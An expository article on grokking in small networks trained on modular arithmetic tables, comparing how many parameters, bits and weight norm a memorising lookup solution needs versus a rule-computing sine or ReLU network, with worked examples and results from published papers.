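# Memorising or generalising: the parameter-count argument for why lookup tables grow with the square of the task size

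## Operation tables, memorising and late generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of known examples. The weights may store each example separately, as a phone book stores numbers, in which case the network is of no use on examples outside that set. Training may instead produce weights that compute the rule behind the examples, so the network also gives correct outputs for new ones.

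Researchers usually study the difference between memorising and generalising with small arithmetic tables, because they know the rule exactly and can list every possible question. A table for p numbers has p² entries, so storing it takes up more and more of a network as p grows, while the rule takes up far less. The usual measure of this space is the parameter count, the number of trainable weights. Researchers mainly use this counting argument to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early on but starts to answer unseen ones correctly only much later.

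### A table with gaps

To add two numbers modulo 5, you add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. The 5 is the modulus, written p. An operation table lists the answer for every pair of inputs. Here is the table for addition modulo 5, with ten of its 25 entries missing.

| a + b | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
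| **a = 1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| **a = 3** | ? | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **a = 4** | 4 | ? | ? | 2 | 3 |

The network trains on the fifteen visible entries, the training pairs, and the experimenter checks it on the ten gaps, the test pairs. The training fraction is the share of pairs in the training set, here 60%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to solving a Sudoku, but unlike in a Sudoku, the visible entries do not determine the rest. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a predictor that has stored 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. These sums do not give it an answer for 2 + 4, whereas a predictor that adds modulo 5 gives 1. Both predictors get the three stored sums right. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that stores the training answers separately and fails on the gaps,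 while a generalising solution is one that computes the rule and so fills the gaps correctly.

Most operation tables have no rule to find. Liu (2023) points out in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* that an N by N table allows N to the power N² different operations. For five numbers, that is about 3 × 10¹⁷, nearly all of them patternless. When Liu trained a small network on one of these random operations, it fitted the training entries but did not generalise. Such a run is a random-label control. The network can succeed only by memorising, so the run shows what memorising looks like by itself. A network can also fail to generalise when the table follows a simple formula. Power and colleagues trained one on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and it never generalised within its training budget, even with 95% of the table to train on.

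### From a pair of numbers to a loss

Experiments use bigger tables than this. In a widely copied set-up from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used addition modulo 113, which has a table of 12,769 pairs. They trained on a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,831, and kept the rest for testing.

The network is a small transformer, the design also used for language models. Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. Each number is represented as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 zeros with a single 1 marking which number it is. The vector for 7 is no nearer to the vector for 8 than to the one for 90, and replacing the numbers with 113 arbitrary symbols would leave the task unchanged. The first weight matrix turns each one-hot vector into that symbol's embedding, a column of 128 trainable numbers. These numbers start out random,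 so the network has to learn any order among the symbols during training.

Networks that generalise usually learn a circular order for the numbers. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where k, the frequency, is how many turns of the circle a full pass through the numbers makes. A network typically uses several frequencies at once, and the main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which handles the wrap-around at p automatically.

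The later layers produce 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score is the network's answer. For training, the scores become probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer:

$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{(x,y)} \log \frac{e^{o_y(x)}}{\sum_{c} e^{o_c(x)}}$$

where D is the number of training pairs, o_c(x) is the logit for answer c on the pair x, and y is the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73. A perfect loss of zero is out of reach, since the probability on the right answer never quite gets to 1.

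Once the network gets every training answer right, training accuracy can't improve, but the loss can still fall. For example, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.51 to 0.01. Training therefore keeps changing the weights. The easy way to lower the loss is to scale up all the logits, which in an ordinary network means larger weights.

Weight decay pulls in the opposite direction. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the combined objective as

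$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with θ for the full list of weights and α for the strength of the decay. Between two settings of the weights that fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller norm has the lower total. In the modulo-113 experiments the decay took about a thousandth off every weight at each step.

### Late and immediate generalisation

Power's group, most of them at OpenAI, came across grokking in 2021. Their best-known run is on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x modulo 97 when multiplied by y. They trained a network on half of the 9,312 pairs. It had about 400,000 weights besides its embeddings, more than eighty for every training pair, so it had ample capacity to memorise the answers. Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to reach the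 same level.

Power and colleagues deliberately made this run extreme to show how late generalisation can begin, switching off weight decay and allowing ten times their usual number of steps. With weight decay on, the modulo-113 networks of Nanda and colleagues fitted their training pairs quickly and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test pairs after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

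Grokking is also far from universal on these tables. In the original report, it occurred near the smallest training sets from which the network generalised at all. With larger sets, the training and test curves ran closer together. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "comprehension" for immediate generalisation, in which test accuracy rises along with training accuracy. It distinguishes this from grokking, memorisation (only training accuracy rises) and confusion (neither rises).

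The boundary between immediate generalisation and grokking depends on the chosen accuracy thresholds. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measure the delay as the number of epochs between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% test accuracy, and count it as zero if the test threshold is reached no later than the training one. They chose a slightly lower test threshold because some runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs, and they did not want to count those as grokking. Zhao prefers the ratio of the two times, which is about a thousand for the division run.

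### One argument, two claims

In its simplest form, roughly as Zhao puts it, the argument compares memorising the results for p² input pairs with learning the one operation they share. Five numbers make 25 pairs, 113 make 12,769, and 401 make 160,801. Because a + b equals b + a, a memorising network could store just p(p + 1)/2 results, or 6,441 for p = 113, but that number still grows with the square of p. A network that learns the rule also needs more parameters as p grows, since every symbol needs its own embedding, but this increase is only proportional to p. Beyond some size, the rule should therefore need fewer parameters to fit the data.

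*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) contains an early statement of the idea that the complexity of memorising increases with the amount of data while the complexity of generalising does not, so there has to be a crossover. The later paper by Nanda and colleagues repeats this in an appendix of speculations, with the line "The two must cross at some point!"

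This version is about the amount of training data, while the p² version is about the size of the table. People often confuse the two, but evidence for one supports the other less than it seems to.

Adding training pairs while p stays at 113 does not change the rule. A network that has learned the rule gets each new pair right without storing anything more, but a memorising network has to store every one. Nanda and colleagues tested this by varying the share of pairs used for training. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, their networks had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Between 30% and 50% they grokked, and from 60% upwards they generalised immediately.

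The argument predicts this, but it is not the only possible explanation. Liu and colleagues explain a minimum training set without referring to the number of parameters needed for storage: below a certain number of examples, the data do not determine the arrangement of embeddings that the rule requires. Which pairs are in the training set also matters, not just how many. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, split the modulo-97 addition table in half so that a + b and b + a always fell on the same side. The training set was as large as in the ordinary random split, where the same network groks, yet test accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions.

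When p increases and the training fraction stays fixed, the number of examples grows as p², but much else changes too, so this isn't just a larger version of the same experiment. With p fixed, any weights that fit the larger training set also fit the smaller one inside it. As Tian and colleagues point out, this nesting doesn't hold when p changes, because the operands and answers are different.

The results lean the way the argument suggests. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the table. At p = 53 (843 training pairs), the networks never generalised under the standard weight decay and grokked only when it was five times as strong. At p = 109 they behaved as they did at 113. At p = 401, with about 48,240 training pairs, they generalised immediately under all six strengths of weight decay tried. Tian and colleagues also found that as the modulus rises, pure memorising disappears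 and immediate generalisation spreads. Grokking occurs mainly in between, so past a certain table size it becomes less common.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the p = 401 result to the much larger quantity of data, but their own follow-up suggests that quantity alone doesn't explain it. Networks trained on 10% of the p = 401 table saw about 16,080 pairs, more than four times as many as had been enough at p = 113, yet they overfitted at once and never generalised. Those trained on 20% generalised immediately. If the number of answers to store were all that mattered, the 10% networks should have been under more pressure to learn the rule than those at p = 113. Three networks at each fraction is a small sample, but the gap is large, and it suggests that what the rule requires also grows with p.

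### From a count to a prediction about training

Parameter counts alone don't establish either claim. The argument requires a difference in size between the two solutions, a pressure in training that favours the smaller one, and an explanation of why the larger one is or isn't learned first.

A network has the same parameter count whether it memorises or generalises, so the relevant difference is how many weights each solution would need if built as economically as possible. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) give a sense of the gap in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*. When they placed the numbers 0 to 66 on a circle by hand, a network with just 20 trainable weights learned addition modulo 67 perfectly. Their network trained from scratch learned the same kind of algorithm, spread over several frequencies, but had 3,216 weights.

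The pressure towards the rule usually comes from weight decay, which penalises the norm of the weights rather than the number in use. The parameter-count argument therefore has to assume that a solution needing fewer weights can also produce the same logits with a smaller norm, which is what Varma and colleagues mean by an efficient circuit. This is plausible when the alternative is a lookup table that must store thousands of unrelated answers, but it is an extra assumption. The evidence that weight decay is necessary is also mixed. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but the million-step division run had no weight decay, so something else in its training must have kept pushing the weights towards the rule, though far more slowly.

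Nanda and Lieberum suggest, and label it speculation, that memorising comes first because the general rule is made of parts that don't help on their own. Circular embeddings don't reduce the loss until later layers can combine the angles, and those layers are no use without the embeddings, so training at first does little to develop either. Memorising an answer doesn't depend on parts working together in this way. Pearce and colleagues mention another possibility, that there may be many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it, so training is more likely to find one of those first.

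Whichever explanation is right, the delay depends on this head start. Varma and colleagues built a toy simulation in which a generalising component competes with a memorising one, and the generalising component needs a smaller parameter norm. The simulation grokked when the generalising component was slower to learn. When the two learned at the same speed, with the difference in norm unchanged, test loss fell together with training loss from the beginning. Real networks can also generalise without a delay. Song and Ye's smaller transformers did so on modular division, even when they had ample room to memorise the training answers. As the networks grew, the time they took to fit random answers dropped faster than the time they took to generalise, and grokking became consistent at a size that tracked the point where the two times crossed.

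## Counting the parameters each solution needs

Filling the p² entries of an operation table with any of p answers gives p^(p²) possible tables. Anything that can specify every one of them, whether a written code or the weights of a network, needs at least as many settings as there are tables. B bits have 2^B settings, so

$$2^B \ge p^{p^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B \ge p^2 \log_2 p$$

A lookup table for p = 113 has 12,769 entries at about 6.82 bits each, or roughly 87,000 bits in total. Nearly every table needs almost that many bits under any coding scheme, because a code ten bits shorter has only 1/1,024 as many settings and so can represent at most one table in 1,024.

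The same limit applies to networks. An architecture with 32-bit weights needs at least 2,722 of them to be able to represent every table modulo 113. In practice it needs many more, because trained networks store far less than 32 bits per weight. A network that only has to fit its training pairs needs log₂ p bits for each pair, or about 26,000 bits for the 3,831 pairs in the standard modulo-113 experiment. If the training fraction is fixed, this requirement still grows as p² log p. Song and Ye calculate the bits needed in their experiments the same way, but they use log₂(p + 2) bits per answer because their network can also output the operator and the equals sign. By their count, half of the division table modulo 113 needs about 43,300 bits.

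This proof is about the whole collection of tables, and it doesn't show that the addition table needs 87,000 bits. That table needs very few, because the instruction "add and keep the remainder" and the value of p determine all 12,769 entries. The p² requirement comes from a storage method that uses no pattern in the answers and so would work equally well for any table. Song and Ye also note that modular arithmetic may have a much more compact algorithmic description, which they leave out of their framework.

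### A network that stores every answer

To see what p² means in weights, it helps to build a memorising network by hand. The building block is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let x_i be 1 if the first number is i and 0 if it isn't, and let y_j do the same for the second number. Each pair (i, j) gets its own hidden unit:

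$$h_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + y_j - 1)$$

If both numbers match, the unit outputs 1. If only one matches, the total is 0, and if neither matches, it is −1, so the output is 0 in both cases. One output weight of 1 connects the unit to the logit for its answer, i + j mod p.

Each unit has four non-zero weights: two for the inputs, one for the constant −1 and one for the output. The whole table modulo 113 needs one unit for each of its 12,769 input pairs, or 4 × 12,769 = 51,076 non-zero weights. Replacing addition with a random table would change which answer each unit connects to, but not the number of weights. If the network has units only for the training pairs, every logit is zero on an unseen pair, and the loss there is 4.73, the same as guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

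Counting only non-zero weights understates the size of this network, because a standard layer connects every hidden unit to every input and output. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a two-layer network built this way, with 3Np weights for N hidden units. With one hidden unit per pair and p = 113, that is 4.3 million weights, nearly all of them zero. However, one unit per pair is a wasteful way to store a table, and better designs can memorise with fewer parameters than examples.

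A network can also save weights by letting one unit serve both a + b and b + a. Suppose the network adds the two one-hot vectors before the hidden layer, so that x_i counts how many times i appears. The unit for i and j becomes ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1). The input (i, i) makes x_i equal to 2, which switches on every unit that involves i, and each of those units adds 1 to a different wrong answer. An extra unit for the double, ReLU(x_i − 1), with an output weight of 2, puts the right answer ahead by 1.

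This version needs 2p² + p weights, or 25,651 for p = 113, just over half the original number. The saving is smaller if the two inputs have separate weights. A unit that handles both input orders then needs four input connections instead of two, and the total falls by only a quarter.

To keep its parameter count from growing with the square of the task size, a network has to use a pattern that relates all the rows of the table. In an addition table, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Zhao shows that waves are a natural way to represent this pattern, because shifting a wave changes only its phase. All the rows can then share the same few waves instead of having separate entries.

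### A network that adds

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) gives the smallest hand-built network of this kind. Its hidden units output the sine of the weighted sum of their inputs, where an ordinary network would use a function such as ReLU. Two such units are enough for any p.

The network again adds the two one-hot vectors before the hidden layer. In one unit, the weight for the number r is the angle 2πr/p, so on the inputs a and b it outputs sin(2π(a+b)/p). In the other unit, every weight is larger by π/4. The two inputs together add a quarter turn, which changes the sine into a cosine, so this unit outputs cos(2π(a+b)/p). The output weights for the answer c are sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p), and the logit is

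$$o_c = \sin\tfrac{2\pi c}{p}\,\sin\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{p} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi c}{p}\,\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{p} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{p}$$

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, one step is 72°, so 3 contributes 216° and 4 contributes 288°. The total is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°. The hidden units output sin 144° = 0.588 and cos 144° = −0.809, which determine the five logits.

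| Answer c | Weight on the sine unit | Weight on the cosine unit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.809 |
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.588 | −0.809 | **1** |
| 3 | −0.588 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 4 | −0.951 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The highest logit is for 2, which is correct. The network has 4p weights, 2p for input and 2p for output. For p = 113, that is 452 weights, compared with 51,076 for the lookup table, and the network gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs.

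More common hidden units can do the same job with more parameters. To get the sine and cosine of a sum from those of its parts, a network has to multiply, as in cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Units that square their input can multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The network needs four products, and each takes two squares, so eight squaring units are enough. With separate weights for the two inputs, each unit has 3p weights, for a total of 24p, or 2,712 when p = 113.

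In Gromov's own solution, each unit squares the sum of two cosines, which produces the wanted wave along with several by-products. A rule linking the phases of each unit's input and output weights keeps the wanted waves in phase. The by-products have random phases, so they largely cancel, and more completely as the number of units grows. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) has a similar proof, for ReLU units with cosine weights, that the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the network gets wider.

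### The cost of naming the numbers

The sine network computes with two units at any p, and it grows only because each number adds four weights. This growth is easy to miss in a transformer. In a one-layer model that Huang and Li train on modular addition, each number has 256 embedding weights and 256 output weights, while the attention and feed-forward layers have about 721,000 weights at any modulus. The weights for individual numbers would outnumber those in the layers only above about p = 1,400. Pearce and colleagues trained a network with 20 weights, none of them for individual numbers, because they placed the numbers on the circle by hand.

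The counting proof shows that when the inputs are arbitrary symbols, any network able to learn addition modulo p must hold an amount of information that grows roughly as p log p. The p symbols can be matched to the numbers in many ways, which for a prime p produce p!/(p − 1) different addition tables. A network that can learn any of these tables has to hold enough information to tell them apart. For p = 113, that is about 606 bits, far fewer than the 87,000 needed for an arbitrary table. A pocket calculator doesn't have this requirement, because its inputs arrive as digits whose meaning its designers built in.

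### Right by a hair

If the number of weights were all that mattered, the two-unit network would be the obvious solution for training to find. Its weakness is how narrowly the right answer wins. The runners-up are the two neighbouring answers, one step away on the circle, and the lead over them is

$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{p} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{p^2}$$

For p = 113, the lead is about 0.0015. The network gets every sum right but assigns the right answer a probability of only 1.9%. Its loss is 3.96, not far below the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

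The remedy is to scale up the output weights, since the input weights are angles and must stay fixed. To put 90% of the probability on the right answer, the output weights have to be about 1,870 times as large, which brings the weight norm to nearly 20,000. The lookup network for the whole table reaches the same 90% with a norm of about 550. Weight decay would therefore favour the lookup table, because the other network's norm is 36 times as large even though it has fewer than a hundredth as many weights.

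Such a small lead also requires precise arithmetic. At p = 997 the lead is 0.00002, but in 16-bit half precision, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the right answer and its neighbours would tie.

Sines aren't to blame for this trade-off between few weights and large ones. Three ReLU units can add modulo p by the schoolroom method. They receive the numbers as ordinary sizes, form s = a + b, and compute

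$$t = s - p\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-p+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-p)\big]$$

The bracket is 0 when s is below p and 1 when s is p or more, so t is the remainder. The logit for c is 2ct − c², which is highest at c = t. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, t is 2 and the five logits are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. This network has 7p + 2 weights, or 793 for p = 113, and the logit for the right answer is always exactly 1 above the next highest. But as written, its largest weight is 25,312 for p = 113 and grows with p².

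### Why several frequencies help

Adding sine units at a higher frequency widens the correct answer's lead better than scaling does. The units so far use frequency 1, at which the numbers go round the circle once. Two more units can run at frequency 10, which multiplies every angle by ten. This moves the neighbouring answer from 1/113 to 10/113 of a turn away, and its logit from this pair of units falls to 0.85.

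Frequency 10 also gives some wrong answers a score close to that of the right one. An answer 34 places off goes round three times and lands 1/113 of a turn from the right answer. At frequency 1, that same answer is almost a third of a turn away. When the network adds the two sets of logits, the right answer scores 1 from each, and no wrong answer scores close to 1 on both.

The lead rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0015 to 0.152, while the number of weights only doubles, to 904. To put 90% probability on the right answer, the output weights now have to be scaled up about 21 times instead of 1,870 times, and the norm falls from nearly 20,000 to about 325. That is well below the full lookup table's norm of 550 and roughly level with the norm of about 300 for a lookup table that stores just the 30% of pairs in the usual training set.

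How many frequencies does a network need as p grows? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, answer this for frequencies chosen at random. Suppose there are m of them and each contributes equally. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

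The number of frequencies needs to grow only as log p. A wrong answer can be confused with the correct one only if the two are close on nearly all the frequencies. The chance of this shrinks by a constant factor with each frequency added, and there are p − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so a multiple of log p is enough. The derivation is partly heuristic because it approximates each cosine by a parabola near its peak and then estimates how many choices of frequency would leave some wrong answer too close.

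With δ at about 0.156 and an even chance of success, the condition becomes m > ln p. For p = 113, ln p is 4.73, so five frequencies, which need 2,260 weights, should give a lead of about 0.78. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed also uses five, but this match shouldn't count for much, because other values of δ and ρ give quite different numbers, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge.

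As a network adds frequencies, the right answer's lead keeps growing, but so does the number of weights. Huang and Li build the extreme case, with all p frequencies and 2p sine units. The waves cancel completely at every wrong answer, so the right answer scores p and the rest score exactly 0. This network has 4p² weights, or 51,076 for p = 113, the same number as the lookup table with one unit per pair. About half of them are redundant, because the frequencies k and p − k give identical cosines, and removing the duplicates leaves 25,312.

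A network can thus compute the rule perfectly and still be as big as the table, and training may even tend to produce such a network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about two-layer networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring units. If the weights give the correct answer the largest possible lead for their size, the network uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. At the theorem's minimum width, it has 12p(p − 1) weights, which for p = 113 is 151,872, or three times as many as the lookup table. Maximising the lead while keeping the weights small can therefore conflict with keeping the parameter count low. McCracken and colleagues find about p/2 frequencies in trained networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. They find only a handful once they add trainable embeddings or more layers, and they can't explain the change.

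With just enough frequencies for a clear lead, the rule costs about p log p.

### The two counts side by side

The rows for several frequencies use the smallest whole number above ln p, as in the example with five.

| | p = 11 | p = 113 | p = 997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the table (p²) | 121 | 12,769 | 994,009 |
| Bits to name an arbitrary table (p² log₂ p) | 419 | 87,087 | 9.9 million |
| **Lookup network**, one unit per pair (4p²) | 484 | 51,076 | 3,976,036 |
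| **Sine network**, one frequency (4p) | 44 | 452 | 3,988 |
| Lead of the right answer with one frequency | 0.159 | 0.0015 | 0.00002 |
| Number of frequencies above ln p | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| **Sine network** with that many frequencies | 132 | 2,260 | 27,916 |
| **Squaring network** with that many frequencies | 792 | 13,560 | 167,496 |

With several frequencies, the sine network is about 4 times smaller than the lookup network at p = 11, 23 times smaller at p = 113 and 142 times smaller at p = 997. The squaring network needs more weights than the lookup network at p = 11 and is reliably smaller only from p = 29. For small tables, which solution is smaller can therefore depend on the type of hidden unit.

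## How much one parameter can store

An arbitrary operation table takes p² log₂ p bits to store, but this implies about p² parameters only if each parameter holds a limited number of bits. A single weight can have many digits. In the table modulo 5, the row for a = 3 is 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, so the weight 34,012 stores the whole row, and a 25-digit weight could store the whole table. The hand-built lookup network doesn't store digits this way, since all its weights are 1 or −1. If later layers can extract the digits of a weight, a network may be able to memorise a table with far fewer than p² parameters.

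### Packing a table into about p weights

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers any N points that lie at least a distance δ apart and at most r from the origin, with labels from C classes. A ReLU network just 12 units wide can give every point its correct label, with a depth of order

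$$\sqrt{N\log N} + \sqrt{\frac{N}{\log N}}\,\max\{\log R, \log C\}, \qquad R = \frac{10\,r N^2\sqrt{\pi d}}{\delta}$$

where d is the number of input coordinates. Because the width is fixed, the parameter count grows in step with the depth, plus d weights to take in the input.

The network first projects all the points onto a line, keeping them at least 2 apart. For general points, proving that a suitable direction exists requires a lemma. For an operation table, numbering the cells is enough. If the first number a contributes 2pa and the second number b contributes 2b, the pair is mapped to 2(pa + b), and consecutive cells are exactly 2 apart.

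The next layers divide the line into intervals. For each interval, the weights include two very long whole numbers. One contains the positions of all the points in the interval, written in binary one after another, and the other contains their labels in the same order. A chain of small blocks, one per interval, checks which interval the input lies in, and the matching block passes on its two numbers.

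The last part of the network decodes the two long numbers. It extracts a position from one and compares it with the input. If they match, it outputs the corresponding label from the other, and if not, it moves on to the next position. The network needs fewer parameters because all the intervals share this decoder.

To extract binary digits, the decoder uses a triangle function built from three ReLU units:

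$$\varphi(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4z-2)\big)$$

The triangle function rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as z goes from ½ to 1. If the long number is written as a fraction between 0 and 1, its first binary digit is 0 when the fraction is on the rising side of the triangle and 1 when it is on the falling side. Applying the function to its own output produces two narrower triangles, and the fraction's side of its new triangle gives the second digit. Applying the function again produces four triangles and gives the third digit. For example, a fraction just above binary 0.101 is on a falling side, then a rising side, then a falling side. Each digit takes a few layers, so the decoder's depth is proportional to the length of the number.

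This also explains the square root. With m intervals, the network needs about m blocks to find the right pair of long numbers and about N/m steps to go through the points stored in that pair. The sum m + N/m is smallest when m is √N.

One-hot pairs meet the theorem's conditions. Each pair has 2p coordinates and lies √2 from the origin. Two pairs are √2 apart if they share one number and 2 apart if they share none, so the separation doesn't shrink as p grows. The number of coordinates must also be at most a constant multiple of √N. It is 2√N for the full table, where N is p², and about 3.7√N for 30% of the table. The network outputs the answer as a single number t, and the logits 2ct − c² from the schoolroom adder turn t into a score for each possible answer c, using another 2p weights.

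Substituting p² for N gives a parameter count of order p√(log p) for any table modulo p, whether or not the table has a pattern. Vardi and colleagues also prove that ReLU networks can't improve on this order when the number of classes grows as a power of N, as it does here. The sine network for addition needs between 4p and about 4p ln p weights, so memorising the table takes about as many parameters as computing the rule.

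Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that about √N parameters are also enough for a transformer to memorise one label for each of N input sequences, up to logarithmic factors. Their transformer needs only one attention layer, which just averages over the tokens, and the rest of the computation happens in deep feed-forward layers. Giving each symbol an embedding adds parameters that grow with the vocabulary, but an operation table has only about p symbols, or √N. Since averaging ignores order, a + b and b + a must have the same label unless the input vectors also mark each number's position.

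### The price in precision and depth

However, the weights have to be extremely precise. The construction divides the full table modulo 113 into about 417 intervals of 31 cells each. Every interval needs one number of about 465 bits to store the positions, at 15 bits each, and another of about 217 bits to store the labels, at 7 bits each. A standard 32-bit weight has 24 bits of precision, enough for three labels. With the constants in the proof, the network would also be several thousand layers deep, and it would probably have at least as many weights as the plain lookup network, which has 51,076. The construction saves weights only for larger tables.

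Vardi and colleagues show that this precision is unavoidable. To memorise N points with N^(1−ε) parameters, where ε is between 0 and ½, a network needs about N^ε bits per parameter, and that many are also enough. The lower bound is the counting proof again. If W weights have B bits each, the network has about WB bits to set, plus a few more per weight to specify which units it connects, and this total has to be at least N. For an operation table, leaving out logarithms, the trade-off looks like this:

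| ε | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p² | constant | p² |
| ¼ | p^1.5 | p^0.5 | p² |
| ½ | p | p | p² |

Storing more than about p bits in each parameter does not reduce the number of parameters any further. The total number of bits therefore always grows with the square of the task size, but the number of parameters does so only if their precision is limited or the network is shallow.

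The condition on depth matters because most experiments on operation tables use networks with very few layers. Vardi and colleagues cite an earlier bound showing that a ReLU network with L layers needs at least about N/(L log N) parameters, however precise its weights are. With a fixed number of layers, an arbitrary table needs at least about p²/log p parameters. The bound doesn't cover attention layers, so it applies directly to the two-layer networks in this literature but not to the transformers.

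Computing the rule takes less precise weights. Even with one frequency, the sine network's rounding errors only have to stay below the right answer's lead over the others, which shrinks as 1/p². Each weight therefore needs a number of bits proportional to log p, and the whole network needs about p log p bits. The rule again needs fewer bits than the table, by a factor of about p.

Packing information tightly can also make weights larger. In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) show that a two-layer ReLU network can fit N points with about 4N/d hidden units, or roughly 4N parameters. The proof assumes that no hyperplane contains more than d of the points, which rules out one-hot pairs because they all lie in one hyperplane. The paper measures total weight by multiplying the size of each unit's output weight by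 the norm of its input weights, then summing over units. On random data, this network's total weight is at least of order N√N. For some sets of labels, any two-layer network that fits them even approximately has a total weight of at least order √N, and a different design in the paper comes close to that minimum. The √N bound may be more relevant to grokking than any parameter count, because weight decay penalises large weights and the bound rises with the number of stored examples.

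Compact memorising networks can be fragile too. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study networks that must still give the right label when an input moves slightly. About √N parameters are enough if the input moves by at most 1/(5N√d) of half the distance between differently labelled points, which is about one part in a million for the table modulo 113. If the input can move by a fixed share of that distance, some datasets with 2p coordinates require on the order of p² parameters. The proof uses a specially constructed dataset, so it doesn't show whether one-hot pairs require that many, and the inputs in these experiments are exact anyway.

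### What trained networks store

The theorems describe the best possible weights, which training may never find. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find a network that memorises with far fewer parameters than examples. The practical measure is capacity, the maximum number of bits a network can store about random labels under a given training procedure.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training GPT-2-style transformers on random strings. In the standard set-up, each string had 64 tokens, each drawn independently from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. A trained network assigns each string a probability, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the number of bits needed to encode the string using the network's predictions. If a string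 needs only 304 bits, the network has stored the other 400.

With small datasets, the networks stored everything. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest number as the network's capacity. Across networks from 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual designs ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. To check the estimate, they kept the number of strings at 4,096 and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens. The estimate predicted the number of stored bits with an average error of 1.7%. They regard their measurements as lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss better solutions.

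Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average measured capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or 9%. Training evidently doesn't produce anything like the packed weights of the √N construction, which would have used the extra precision.

According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits barely changed this figure, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits.

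The closest thing to a direct measurement for an operation table comes from *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts, each of which assigned an answer to a pair of symbols. One set had 96 symbols for each position and 96 possible answers, so it was a random 96 by 96 operation table. The smallest transformer that learned all 9,216 entries had a width of 45 and about 33,600 weights, which works out to 1.8 bits per weight. It was hardly any smaller than a hand-built lookup network for a table of this size, which has 36,864 non-zero weights.

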